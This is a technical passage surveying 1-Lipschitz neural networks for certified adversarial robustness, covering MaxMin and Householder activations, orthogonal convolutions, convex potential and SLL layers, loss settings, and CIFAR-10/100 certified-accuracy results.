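Many classifiers also shrink the grid by moving the window two positions at a time. Li and colleagues replace this with a rearrangement that turns each 2 by 2 block of values in a channel into four channels at one position, so a 32 by 32 image with 3 channels becomes a 16 by 16 grid with 12 channels. The rearrangement only moves values, so it preserves the gradient norm exactly.

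### Pairing the channels

In a convolutional layer, MaxMin compares two channels at the same position. The channels are paired before training, for example 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so the number of channels must be even. Comparing two neighbouring positions instead would treat the members of each pair differently, so the layer would no longer do the same thing at every position, as a convolution does.

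How MaxMin pairs the channels does not limit what the network can represent, as long as the surrounding layers can be any orthogonal convolutions. Permuting the channels is an orthogonal operation, so the convolution before MaxMin can include any permutation and the convolution after it can undo it. The pairing can still affect training, since the convolutions have to learn to send features worth comparing to the same pair. MaxMin always folds the plane of a pair's two values along its diagonal, whereas Householder activations learn the direction of the fold.

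### Margins, temperature and underfitting

Preserving the gradient norm allows a 1-Lipschitz network to have a large slope, but the network still cannot enlarge its scores freely, so a larger margin on one image may cause it to misclassify another. The loss function determines how training balances margin against accuracy.

Li and colleagues used a hinge loss, which penalizes an image only while its margin is below a target. On CIFAR-10, the target was 0.7071. Dividing by √2 gives a radius of 0.5, about 3.5 times the radius of 36/255 at which they measured certified accuracy. On MNIST, the target was 2.12, which corresponds to a radius of 1.5, slightly below the test radius of 1.58.

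Many later networks use an adjusted version of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. The adjusted version, which Brau and colleagues describe, first subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t. For a 1-Lipschitz network, m is typically √2·ε, the margin needed to certify a prediction at radius ε.

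An example with ten classes shows the effect of the temperature. Suppose the correct score is 0.4 above the other nine, which are equal, and the offset is 0.2, the value for radius 36/255. After the offset, the correct score leads by 0.2. Brau and colleagues also multiply the loss by t, so the gradient on the correct score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class:

| Temperature | Probability of the correct class | Size of the gradient |
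|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |

The image already has a certificate at the chosen radius. At a temperature of 1, training still pushes hard to enlarge its margin, while at 0.02 training concentrates on images nearer the threshold instead. This is consistent with Brau and colleagues' report that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower clean accuracy. Two activations can therefore be compared fairly only if both networks use suitable loss settings.

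Other losses limit the margin more directly. GloRo, from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, adds an artificial class whose score is the highest competing score plus √2·ε·L, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The network predicts this class, and so abstains, when the true margin is too small for a certificate. Ordinary cross-entropy over the enlarged set of classes then trains accuracy and certification together. A more recent loss puts less weight on images whose margin is well above the target, so that the network can use its limited capacity for the rest.

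These losses address the underfitting that Prach and Lampert observed in 1-Lipschitz networks, but a shortage of data also matters. Brau and colleagues report that adding generated images to the training set has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 per cent, and that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent. If the networks only lacked the capacity to fit their training images, more images would not be expected to help this much.

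### The cost of orthogonality

On CIFAR-10, a training step of the larger network took 0.041 seconds with ordinary convolutions and 0.138 seconds with BCOP, about 3.4 times as long. Most of the increase came from enforcing a Lipschitz constraint, since spectral normalization took 0.113 seconds and RKO took 0.120. Li and colleagues ran 20 Björck steps for every matrix in each forward pass.

The relative slowdown can be much smaller in large networks. BCOP builds its kernel once per training step, and the time this takes depends on the number of channels, not on the number or size of the images. The default convolution in Orthogonium, Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution, combines BCOP with RKO and also handles strides, which BCOP could not do. Boissin and colleagues found that it took at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution on ImageNet with batches of 256 images.

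SOC also needs less computation and memory than it first did. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) showed how to compute the gradient of a layer's weights with a single convolution, however many the forward pass uses. Orthogonium merges the series into one larger kernel once per training step, which saves memory because the program no longer stores the result of every term. The speedup is limited because convolution software is fastest with small kernels. Since the merged kernel is a single convolution, it needs wrap-around padding to be exactly orthogonal, by the argument of Li and colleagues.

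Orthogonium also provides the almost-orthogonal layers of Prach and Lampert for when exact orthogonality takes too much compute. These layers are fast and rescale the kernel so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Some singular values can stay below 1, however, so the layers can lose some of the gradient norm that MaxMin preserves.

Orthogonium proves the properties of its layers and also tests them numerically. The tests compute the singular values of each convolution in two ways and the full Jacobian of each activation on small random inputs. They revealed that the original code for one Householder activation omitted a factor of 1/√2, which made the activation √2-Lipschitz. Such an error can invalidate every certificate computed for a network.

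Lipschitz networks can also be used for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) trains them on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. For a 1-Lipschitz network, each correctly labelled pixel has its own certified radius, and an attack that flips several pixels needs a squared length of at least the sum of their squared radii. The number of squared radii that can be added, smallest first, before the sum exceeds ε² is therefore an upper bound on the number of pixels that an attack of length ε can flip. For example, an attack of length 0.3 cannot flip two pixels with radii of 0.2 and 0.25, because 0.04 + 0.0625 exceeds 0.09. The bound is pessimistic because there may be no attack that produces the worst combination of score changes. Massena and colleagues computed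 certificates for 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing.

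## Householder activations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

A Householder activation generalizes MaxMin by making the direction of the fold learnable. Singla and colleagues introduced it for certified image classifiers, along with a looser constraint on the last layer and an extra loss term. Their highest certified accuracies at radius 108/255 come from combining the activation with the extra loss term and, on CIFAR-100, the looser constraint as well, so the activation accounts for only part of the gain.

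### A reflection on one side of a hyperplane

Let v be a vector of length 1. The hyperplane vᵀz = 0 contains every vector perpendicular to v and divides the space into two halves. The activation leaves one half alone and reflects the other onto it:

σ(z) = z if vᵀz > 0,

σ(z) = (I − 2vvᵀ) z if vᵀz ≤ 0.

The matrix I − 2vvᵀ, a Householder reflection, reverses the component of z along v and keeps everything perpendicular to v. A single formula covers both cases:

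σ(z) = z + 2 ReLU(−vᵀz) v.

ReLU does no harm here because z also reaches the output directly. Convex potential layers extend this idea to whole residual steps. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) uses a similar rewriting to characterise all the quadratic constraints that the activation satisfies. The Lipschitz bounds of Pauli and colleagues rely on constraints of this type.

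The two cases agree on the hyperplane, where vᵀz = 0 and therefore (I − 2vvᵀ)z = z − 2v(vᵀz) = z. So the activation is continuous. Its Jacobian is either I or H = I − 2vvᵀ, and

HᵀH = I − 4vvᵀ + 4v(vᵀv)vᵀ = I,

because vᵀv = 1. Both matrices are orthogonal, so the activation is GNP in the strict sense for every choice of v. It is also 1-Lipschitz. In coordinates where v is one of the axes, it takes the absolute value of one coordinate and leaves the others unchanged.

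### Why the Jacobian can change only by a reflection

Theorem 1 of Singla and colleagues shows that a designer of piecewise linear GNP activations has no alternative to such reflections. Suppose that a map equals Q₁z on one side of the hyperplane vᵀz = 0 and Q₂z on the other, where Q₁ and Q₂ are different orthogonal matrices. The map is continuous if and only if

Q₂ = Q₁(I − 2vvᵀ).

If the equation holds, the two formulas agree on the hyperplane by the calculation above. The published proof of the other direction solves for the matrix Q₂ − Q₁. A shorter proof uses geometry:

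1. Continuity requires Q₁z = Q₂z for every z on the hyperplane.
2. Let M = Q₁ᵀQ₂. This matrix is orthogonal, and by step 1 it leaves every vector on the hyperplane in place.
3. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles. Since v has length 1 and is perpendicular to the hyperplane, Mv has the same two properties, so Mv is either v or −v.
4. If Mv = v, then M is the identity and Q₁ = Q₂, which the assumption excludes. So Mv = −v, which means that M = I − 2vvᵀ and Q₂ = Q₁M.

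The theorem also holds if the map has this form only in a small open region around a point on the hyperplane, because the hyperplane's points in that region span the whole hyperplane.

A reflection has determinant −1, so the determinant of the Jacobian changes sign at every such boundary. For example, a continuous map cannot be the identity on one side of a line and a quarter turn on the other, because both have determinant 1.

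The theorem also applies to sorting. When two values in a group change order, GroupSort swaps two entries, and a swap is a reflection. Singla and colleagues conclude that every GroupSort activation is a special case of a Householder activation. For groups larger than two, this is true only if the activation may apply several reflections in sequence, because sorting three values has six linear regions and the activation defined above has two. Bubble sort is such a sequence, since each of its comparisons is one Householder activation with v = (1, −1)/√2 on the two units it compares.

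### Two units and an angle

For two units, an angle θ describes every possible reflection. Setting v = (sin(θ/2), −cos(θ/2)) gives

σ(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂) if z₁ sin(θ/2) > z₂ cos(θ/2),

σ(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ, z₁ sin θ − z₂ cos θ) otherwise.

The fold lies along the line through the origin at angle θ/2 to the first axis. When θ = π/2, sin(θ/2) and cos(θ/2) are equal, so the condition becomes z₁ > z₂. If it fails, the output is (z₂, z₁), so the activation is MaxMin.

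Now take θ = 120° and the input (1, 3). The fold is at 60°, and 1 · 0.866 is smaller than 3 · 0.5, so the activation reflects the point:

(−0.5 · 1 + 0.866 · 3, 0.866 · 1 + 0.5 · 3) ≈ (2.10, 2.37).

The output's squared length is 4.40 + 5.60 = 10, the same as the input's, 1² + 3². MaxMin would have returned (3, 1). On the backward pass, the same matrix turns the gradient (0.6, 0.8) into about (0.39, 0.92), which still has length 1. The input (1, 1.5) lies below the 60° line, so the activation leaves it unchanged, whereas MaxMin would swap its entries.

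### Pairs of channels

The definition works for any number of units, but a single reflection of all m units produces only two linear regions. Splitting the units into m/2 pairs and applying a separate reflection to each pair produces up to 2^(m/2) regions, the same number as MaxMin. For 32 units, that is up to 65,536 regions instead of 2.

Singla and colleagues pair the first half of a convolutional layer's channels with the second half. Each pair of channels has one angle, which applies at every position in the image. A layer with 32 channels on a 32 by 32 grid therefore has 16,384 pairs of values but only 16 angles to learn. All angles start at 90°, so the network begins training as a MaxMin network.

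Householder activations require little extra computation. A 40-layer network took 17.19 seconds to classify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with either activation, and the largest relative difference in time at any depth was about 9 per cent.

Applying the same fold a second time changes nothing, but a second fold at a different angle can add linear regions. Singla and colleagues construct an activation of order n instead of applying folds one after another. It divides the plane into 2n sectors and applies one orthogonal matrix in each. For the activation to be continuous, the sectors whose matrices are reflections must cover 180° in total, which leaves 2n − 1 free angles. Constructing a version for more than two units that needs a fixed number of reflections, regardless of order, is an open problem in the paper.

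### A rotation, MaxMin and a rotation back

A learned angle does not extend the set of functions that a network with free orthogonal weights can compute. Let R be the rotation by θ/2 − 45°. Then

σ(z) = R · MaxMin(Rᵀz).

The first rotation moves the fold line from θ/2 to 45°, where MaxMin folds the plane, and the second reverses that rotation. For θ = 120°, R rotates by 15°. Rotating (1, 3) back by 15° gives about (1.74, 2.64), MaxMin swaps the entries to (2.64, 1.74), and rotating forward by 15° gives (2.10, 2.37), as before.

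The neighbouring layers can absorb both rotations. If the layer before the activation has weights W and the layer after it has weights W′, a MaxMin network with weights RᵀW and W′R, and with the first layer's bias also multiplied by Rᵀ, computes the same function. Multiplying by a rotation does not change singular values, so the new weights meet the same constraint. In a convolutional network, all positions share the angle, so the rotation is a 1×1 orthogonal convolution. MaxMin is also the Householder activation with θ = 90°, so each kind of network can reproduce the other.

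Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues (2022) state in *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* that, on a closed and bounded domain, networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers represent the same functions whether the activation is the absolute value, GroupSort, Householder or parametric ReLU with a learnable slope between −1 and 1 for negative inputs. Householder networks therefore cannot represent any function that MaxMin networks cannot, as *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* points out. Hu and colleagues use the same kind of argument for LipNeXt, writing MaxMin as a rotation, an absolute value on half of the units and a rotation back.

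If the layers can absorb the rotations, any gain from learning the angles must come from training. The SOC layers in the experiments below cannot always absorb them, because combining a rotation with the exponential of a small skew-symmetric kernel does not, in general, give the exponential of another small kernel. A learned angle may therefore let these networks represent some additional functions by making up for a restriction of the convolution.

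### Last layer normalization

The second change concerns the final weight matrix, which has one row per class. If this matrix is orthogonal, each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. To raise the score of one class, a training step has to turn that class's row, because the row cannot grow, and the other rows must then turn to stay perpendicular. Singla and colleagues argue that learning one class therefore interferes with what the network has learned about the others. Each row must stay perpendicular to 9 others on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100.

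Last layer normalization (LLN) keeps each row at length 1 but lets the rows point in any direction. The network is then no longer 1-Lipschitz as a whole, so the usual radius M/√2 does not apply. However, all the layers before the last one still form a 1-Lipschitz function g. The difference between the scores of classes l and i is (w_l − w_i)ᵀg(x) plus a constant, where w_l and w_i are the rows, so its slope is at most ‖w_l − w_i‖. The certified radius for the predicted class l is therefore

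the smallest value of (f_l(x) − f_i(x)) / ‖w_l − w_i‖ over all other classes i.

For perpendicular rows the denominator is √2, which gives the old formula. For rows 60° apart the denominator is 1, and a score difference of 0.30 certifies a radius of 0.30 instead of 0.212. At 120° the same difference certifies only 0.173. The class with the second-highest score does not always determine the radius, because another class may have a larger denominator.

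The formula is valid even without normalized rows, but the rows then grew long during training and the certificates shrank. Long rows let the network reduce its cross-entropy loss without moving images further from the decision boundary.

### Certificate regularization

The third change adds a reward for large certified radii to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − γ · max(0, M/√2).

Cross-entropy hardly enlarges an image's margin once the loss on that image is small, but the new term continues to enlarge it. An earlier version of the term had no maximum, so it also counted negative margins. Singla and colleagues found that this version penalised misclassified images so heavily that the radii of correctly classified images stayed small. With the maximum, misclassified images contribute nothing to the term.

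Raising the coefficient γ increases certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. On 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, raising γ from 0 to 1 in a five-layer network increased certified accuracy at 108/255 from 26.92 to 34.60 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 75.82 to 73.86 per cent. The paper selects γ = 0.5, although the descriptions of its result tables give 0.1. The results fit 0.5 better. With five layers, the term adds 4.99 points to certified accuracy at 108/255 on the test set. On the held-out images, it adds 4.96 points with γ = 0.5 and 0.94 with γ = 0.1.

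### The gain on CIFAR-10

The experiments use the LipConvnet networks of Singla and Feizi, with 5 to 40 layers and SOC convolutions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and certified accuracy is measured at radius 108/255. The second-to-last column gives the change in certified accuracy from replacing MaxMin with the Householder activation, and the last column gives the further change from adding certificate regularization. None of these networks uses LLN.

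| Layers | Clean, MaxMin | Clean, Householder | Certified, MaxMin | Certified, Householder | Gain from activation | Further gain from regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.78 | 76.30 | 27.09 | 27.39 | +0.30 | +4.99 |
| 10 | 76.45 | 76.86 | 29.15 | 29.90 | +0.75 | +4.25 |
| 15 | 76.68 | 77.41 | 29.66 | 31.10 | +1.44 | +4.37 |
| 20 | 76.90 | 76.99 | 31.08 | 30.99 | −0.09 | +5.05 |
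| 25 | 75.24 | 76.37 | 28.60 | 29.83 | +1.23 | +5.09 |
| 30 | 74.51 | 75.25 | 28.05 | 29.35 | +1.30 | +4.73 |
| 35 | 73.73 | 75.44 | 27.20 | 30.85 | +3.65 | +4.36 |
| 40 | 71.63 | 73.24 | 24.13 | 28.48 | +4.35 | +4.39 |

LipConvnet-15, the network highlighted in the paper's summary, gains 5.81 points of certified accuracy and loses 0.29 points of clean accuracy. The activation adds 1.44 of those certified points and the regularization adds 4.37. The regularization adds between 4 and 5 points at every depth, while the activation adds at most 1.44 points in networks of up to 30 layers and much more at 35 and 40 layers.

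At the smaller radius of 36/255, the regularization adds only 0.25 to 1.05 points of certified accuracy. The activation changes certified accuracy by −0.11 to +3.73 points, again with the largest gains in the deepest networks. Regularization also lowers clean accuracy by 0.63 to 1.19 points relative to the same Householder network without it.

The tables do not include MaxMin with certificate regularization. The regularization would probably help MaxMin too, since the loss term does not depend on the activation, but the experiments do not show by how much.

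### The decline with depth

The MaxMin network reaches its best clean accuracy, 76.90 per cent, at 20 layers and falls to 71.63 per cent at 40. Over the same range, its certified accuracy at 108/255 falls by 6.95 points, from 31.08 to 24.13 per cent, compared with 2.51 points for the Householder network. The Householder activation thus gives its largest gains where the MaxMin network has deteriorated most.

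Gradient attenuation is unlikely to explain the decline, because both the convolutions and the activations preserve the gradient norm. Even with 40 layers, SOC's approximation error raises the Lipschitz constant to at most 1.0001. The type of orthogonal convolution makes a much larger difference. With MaxMin and 40 layers, certified accuracy at 108/255 is 24.13 per cent for SOC, 9.08 for BCOP and 3.81 for the Cayley transform. All three are orthogonal, so the difference must come from how well they train or which orthogonal convolutions they can represent.

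LLN also helps the 40-layer network, adding 2.99 points at 108/255 with MaxMin, though it hardly affects CIFAR-10 results at most depths. The order-2 Householder activation adds only 0.77 points and has lower clean accuracy than MaxMin, 70.90 per cent, even though it can have twice as many linear regions per pair as the order-1 version. If greater flexibility explained the gain, order 2 should have done at least as well as order 1.

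### The gain on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, Singla and colleagues add LLN first, then the Householder activation and then the regularization. In the text, they measure the Householder networks' gain over the original MaxMin network, so it includes the effect of LLN. The fair comparison is with the row for MaxMin with LLN. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with certified accuracy at radius 108/255.

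| Layers | Clean, MaxMin | Clean, MaxMin + LLN | Clean, Householder + LLN | Certified, MaxMin | Certified, MaxMin + LLN | Certified, Householder + LLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.71 | 45.86 | 46.36 | 9.99 | 13.21 | 13.12 |
| 10 | 43.72 | 46.88 | 47.96 | 11.16 | 13.87 | 14.48 |
| 15 | 42.92 | 47.72 | 47.72 | 10.73 | 13.76 | 13.81 |
| 20 | 43.06 | 46.86 | 47.71 | 11.20 | 14.10 | 14.57 |
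| 25 | 43.37 | 46.32 | 47.70 | 10.85 | 13.86 | 14.57 |
| 30 | 42.87 | 46.18 | 46.80 | 11.21 | 13.52 | 14.31 |
| 35 | 42.42 | 45.22 | 46.21 | 10.96 | 13.25 | 14.13 |
| 40 | 41.84 | 42.94 | 45.84 | 10.28 | 11.99 | 14.07 |

LLN raises certified accuracy by 1.71 to 3.22 points. Changing the activation after that shifts it by −0.09 to +2.08 points, and by less than one point at every depth below 40. For LipConvnet-15, the whole 4.80-point gain in clean accuracy comes from LLN. Certificate regularization adds another 0.69 to 1.67 points of certified accuracy, much less than on CIFAR-10.

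### Repeated runs and later results

Singla and colleagues report one result per network, without repeated runs or error bars. Across both datasets, the Householder activation improves certified accuracy at 108/255 in 14 of 16 comparisons. This consistency suggests a small real benefit, but a single comparison cannot show its size.

*Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, a later paper from the same group, gives a rough idea of the variation. It trains LipConvnets on CIFAR-10 with SOC, MaxMin and LLN, nominally the same combination as one set of networks in the 2021 paper. With 30 layers, certified accuracy at 108/255 was 26.93 per cent in the 2021 paper and 29.16 per cent in the later one. With 40 layers, clean accuracy was 74.03 per cent in the 2021 paper and 71.33 per cent in the later one. Differences in the setup may explain part of these gaps, but they are larger than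 most of the gains from the activation.

The later paper also reproduces the decline with depth. Between 15 and 40 layers, the clean accuracy of its MaxMin baseline falls from 77.78 to 71.33 per cent, and certified accuracy at 108/255 falls from 31.38 to 26.06 per cent. The paper does not test the gain from the Householder activation, because all its networks use MaxMin.

Two changes, to the last layer and the pooling layers, remove most of this decline without changing the activation. The first replaces the last linear layer with a small network with one hidden layer. Since everything before it is 1-Lipschitz, a radius certified for the small network's input also holds for the image. The second replaces max pooling, which keeps the larger of two values, with the distance from the pair of values to a learned curve in the plane. With both changes, going from 15 to 40 layers lowers clean accuracy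 from 79.44 to 78.41 per cent and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 38.30 to 37.30 per cent. At 40 layers, certified accuracy is 11.24 points higher than the MaxMin baseline's, so a network of this depth can train well with MaxMin.

An independent comparison on other tasks found little difference between the two activations. Ducotterd and colleagues estimated the Wasserstein distance between real and generated MNIST digits with orthonormal weights, training each network five times. Higher estimates are better:

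| Layers | ReLU | GroupSort | Householder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.727 | 1.189 | 1.165 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 1.369 | 1.369 |
| 7 | 0.960 | 1.436 | 1.440 |

GroupSort used groups of eight in the three-layer networks and groups of two (MaxMin) in the deeper ones. The standard deviations were at most 0.003, so the only clear difference is in the three-layer networks, where GroupSort did better.

Ducotterd and colleagues also trained networks of eight BCOP convolutions to remove noise from photographs. At three noise levels, the Householder and MaxMin networks differed by at most 0.07 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, and both beat ReLU by about 0.3 to 0.4 decibels. On a simpler task, fitting a rapidly oscillating function of one variable with spectrally normalized weights, networks with Householder or absolute value activations tended to get stuck in poor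 solutions. They did not measure certified accuracy, so their results do not directly test the gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the results are consistent with the equivalence between Householder and MaxMin networks.

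## Convex potential layers: ReLU inside a residual step

ReLU wastes the Lipschitz budget when the whole gradient has to pass through it. In a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input, part of the gradient bypasses the activation. One such layer computes the absolute value function exactly:

x + 2 ReLU(−x) = |x|.

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, generalize this to the convex potential layer (CPL):

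f(x) = x − (2/‖P‖²) Pᵀ ReLU(Px + b).

P is the layer's weight matrix, and its transpose is applied after the activation. Setting P = (−1) and b = 0 gives the function |x|. Bounding the two terms of the formula separately gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 + 2 = 3, but the true constant is 1.

### A step down a convex surface

Meunier and colleagues treat a residual network as a series of steps along a path. If two points slide down the same convex (bowl-shaped) surface, they never move apart. The surface for a CPL has the height

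½ Σ ReLU(pᵢ·x + bᵢ)²,

where the pᵢ are the rows of P. Its gradient is Pᵀ ReLU(Px + b), so the layer takes one step downhill. Paths that rotate instead of descending lead to the Cayley and SOC layers described earlier.

A single step can overshoot the bottom of the bowl, so the step length h needs a limit. To find it, take two inputs x and y and write

- d = x − y,
- u = Pd, the difference between the inputs to the ReLU units,
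- s for the difference between their outputs.

ReLU never decreases and has slope at most 1, so each sᵢ lies between 0 and uᵢ, which gives sᵢ² ≤ sᵢuᵢ. Summing over the units gives ‖s‖² ≤ s·u. Therefore

‖f(x) − f(y)‖² = ‖d − hPᵀs‖²

= ‖d‖² − 2h s·u + h²‖Pᵀs‖²

≤ ‖d‖² − h(2 − h‖P‖²)‖s‖².

The layer is 1-Lipschitz if h ≤ 2/‖P‖². With any shorter positive step, the last term is strictly negative whenever s is not zero, so the layer brings the two points closer together. Only the longest allowed step, h = 2/‖P‖², can preserve length while the units are active, and the CPL formula uses this step.

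The power method estimates ‖P‖ from below, so it can make the step too long. If the estimate is 1 per cent too low, the layer can stretch a vector by about 4 per cent. Meunier and colleagues run one iteration per training step and 100 before certification.

### One unit reflects, several can lose gradient

If P has a single row v of length 1 and b = 0, the layer returns x where v·x ≤ 0 and x − 2v(v·x) elsewhere. Meunier and colleagues note that this is a Householder activation, so a ReLU step with one unit preserves the gradient norm.

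A layer with several units need not preserve it. Take P = diag(1, 0.5) and b = 0, so that ‖P‖ = 1. Where both units are active, the Jacobian is

I − 2PᵀP = diag(1 − 2, 1 − 0.5) = diag(−1, 0.5).

The gradient's first component keeps its magnitude but changes sign, and its second component is halved. Backpropagation turns a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) into (−0.6, 0.4), so its length falls from 1 to 0.72.

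In general, let s be a singular value of the matrix formed by the active rows of P. The layer multiplies the matching part of the gradient by 1 − 2s²/‖P‖²:

| s/‖P‖ | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.707 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 |

Small singular values barely shrink the gradient in a CPL, whereas a spectrally normalized linear layer would multiply the gradient by s/‖P‖, removing nearly all of it. A CPL shrinks the gradient most when s/‖P‖ is near 0.707.

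If the rows of P are perpendicular and equally long, the singular values of the active rows all equal ‖P‖, so the layer is GNP. MaxMin is an example, where P has one row for each pair of units, with entries (−1, 1)/√2 on that pair.

The impossibility theorem of Anil and colleagues does not apply because it assumes that the whole backpropagated vector passes through the activation slopes, the diagonal matrix D. For a vector v, a CPL returns

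v − (2/‖P‖²) PᵀDPv,

where D affects only the second term. If one counts the whole layer as the activation instead, it is generally not elementwise, and in the one-unit case |x| it is not monotone.

### SLL: a separate step length for each unit

A CPL uses the same step length for every unit, and the longest stretch of P determines it. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, replace the number ‖P‖² with a diagonal matrix T:

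f(x) = x − 2PᵀT⁻¹ ReLU(Px + b).

This layer is 1-Lipschitz if T − PPᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. The proof is the one above, with each unit weighted by its own entry of T. Setting T = ‖P‖²I gives the CPL.

To find a suitable T without an iterative method, they use the Gershgorin circle theorem. One consequence is that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The resulting SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) uses

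Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |PPᵀ|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ,

where the qᵢ are positive numbers that the network learns along with the weights. The name refers to semidefinite programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with such eigenvalue conditions. With all qᵢ equal, T is the rescaling from the almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) of Prach and Lampert.

For P = diag(1, 0.5), this formula gives T = diag(1, 0.25). Where both units are active, the Jacobian is −I, so the SLL recovers all the gradient norm that the CPL lost. The SLL does not help when the rows overlap. For the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with equal qᵢ, both entries of T are 1.6, which equals ‖P‖², so the SLL is the same as the CPL. If only the first unit is active, the gradient along the first row is multiplied by 1 − 2/1.6 = −0.25 and loses three quarters of its size.

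### Sorting does not fit inside the step

Araujo and colleagues point out that their proof does not cover GroupSort, because the proof requires the same condition on each unit that made LipSDP inapplicable to MaxMin.

The exclusion is not just a weakness of the proof. With P = I, putting MaxMin in place of ReLU in the CPL gives x − 2 MaxMin(x). Where x₂ > x₁, its Jacobian is

[1 −2; −2 1],

which turns (1, −1) into (3, −3). The layer is 3-Lipschitz, so a fair experiment cannot simply exchange the two activations inside the step.

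MaxMin can still go between the layers. In preliminary experiments for *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) found that alternating CPL or SLL layers with MaxMin worked better than using the layers alone, but they do not report the size of the gain. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* also tests activations placed next to CPLs.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

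Meunier and colleagues, and later Araujo and colleagues, trained networks that used only the ReLU inside these layers. The table compares their largest networks with others on CIFAR-10 by clean accuracy and by certified accuracy at three radii, in per cent.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
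| SOC, 20 layers | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| SOC, Householder and certificate regularization | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL, as first published | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| SLL, corrected | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |

The CPL network beats the plain SOC and Cayley networks at every radius, but it has 236 million parameters, compared with 27 million for SOC and 21 million for Cayley, and an epoch of training took about three times as long as for SOC. On CIFAR-100, SOC was slightly ahead, with 34.4 per cent certified accuracy at 36/255 against 33.4 per cent for CPL.

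Meunier and colleagues suspect that lost slope reduces their networks' certified accuracy, because a CPL only has an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, while Cayley and SOC layers preserve length. Their attack results fit this explanation, since a network whose true slope is well below 1 can resist attacks that its certificate does not rule out. Under a projected gradient descent attack of radius 0.8 on CIFAR-10, their smallest network was over 10 points more accurate than a 10-layer SOC network. However, the attack used only 10 iterations, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

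The SLL results had to be corrected because the original code added 10⁻⁶ to the denominator of qⱼ/qᵢ to avoid dividing by zero. This makes Tᵢᵢ too small and the step too long. If qᵢ falls to 10⁻⁶, the step doubles, and a single unit that should reflect its direction multiplies it by −3 instead. Hu and colleagues found the error, and Araujo and colleagues then retrained the networks with exp(qᵢ) in place of qᵢ, which removes the need for the added constant. Certified accuracy at 108/255 fell by 4.2 points for the largest network, and SLL lost its lead over AOL at 72/255 and 108/255. On CIFAR-100 the corrected SLL still beats AOL at every radius tested.

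Much of the gap between CPL and SLL at large radii probably comes from the margins used in their training losses. Araujo and colleagues trained with an offset of 1.5·√2, the margin needed to certify a radius of 1.5. Meunier and colleagues used a margin of 0.7, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.5.

### Seven layer types with equal training time

Prach and colleagues removed these differences by giving every layer type the same architecture, loss and optimizer. They limited training by time instead of by epochs, to 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU, so that slow layers could not benefit from extra computation. They trained networks in up to four sizes, from 1.5 to 100 million parameters, and used 16 trial runs to tune the learning rate and weight decay for each configuration.

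The table gives the percentage certified accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours for the best size of each layer type. LOT is another orthogonal convolution and, like the Cayley layer, works on each frequency of the image separately. Imagenette is a small dataset of larger photographs.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
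| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

CPL beats the orthogonal BCOP and Cayley layers on all four datasets and is the best layer on Imagenette. SOC, which is orthogonal up to a small approximation error, is the best layer on both CIFAR datasets. With the same loss, CPL also beats SLL on all four datasets, even though SLL has a more flexible step.

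Prach and colleagues had considered that layers which can shrink the gradient might train poorly, but found no evidence of this. Whether a layer contains a skip connection mattered more. They conclude that layers with one, including CPL, SLL and SOC, generally perform better. They suggest that a layer that starts training close to the identity suits MaxMin, which otherwise reduces the variation in the signal as it passes through the network.

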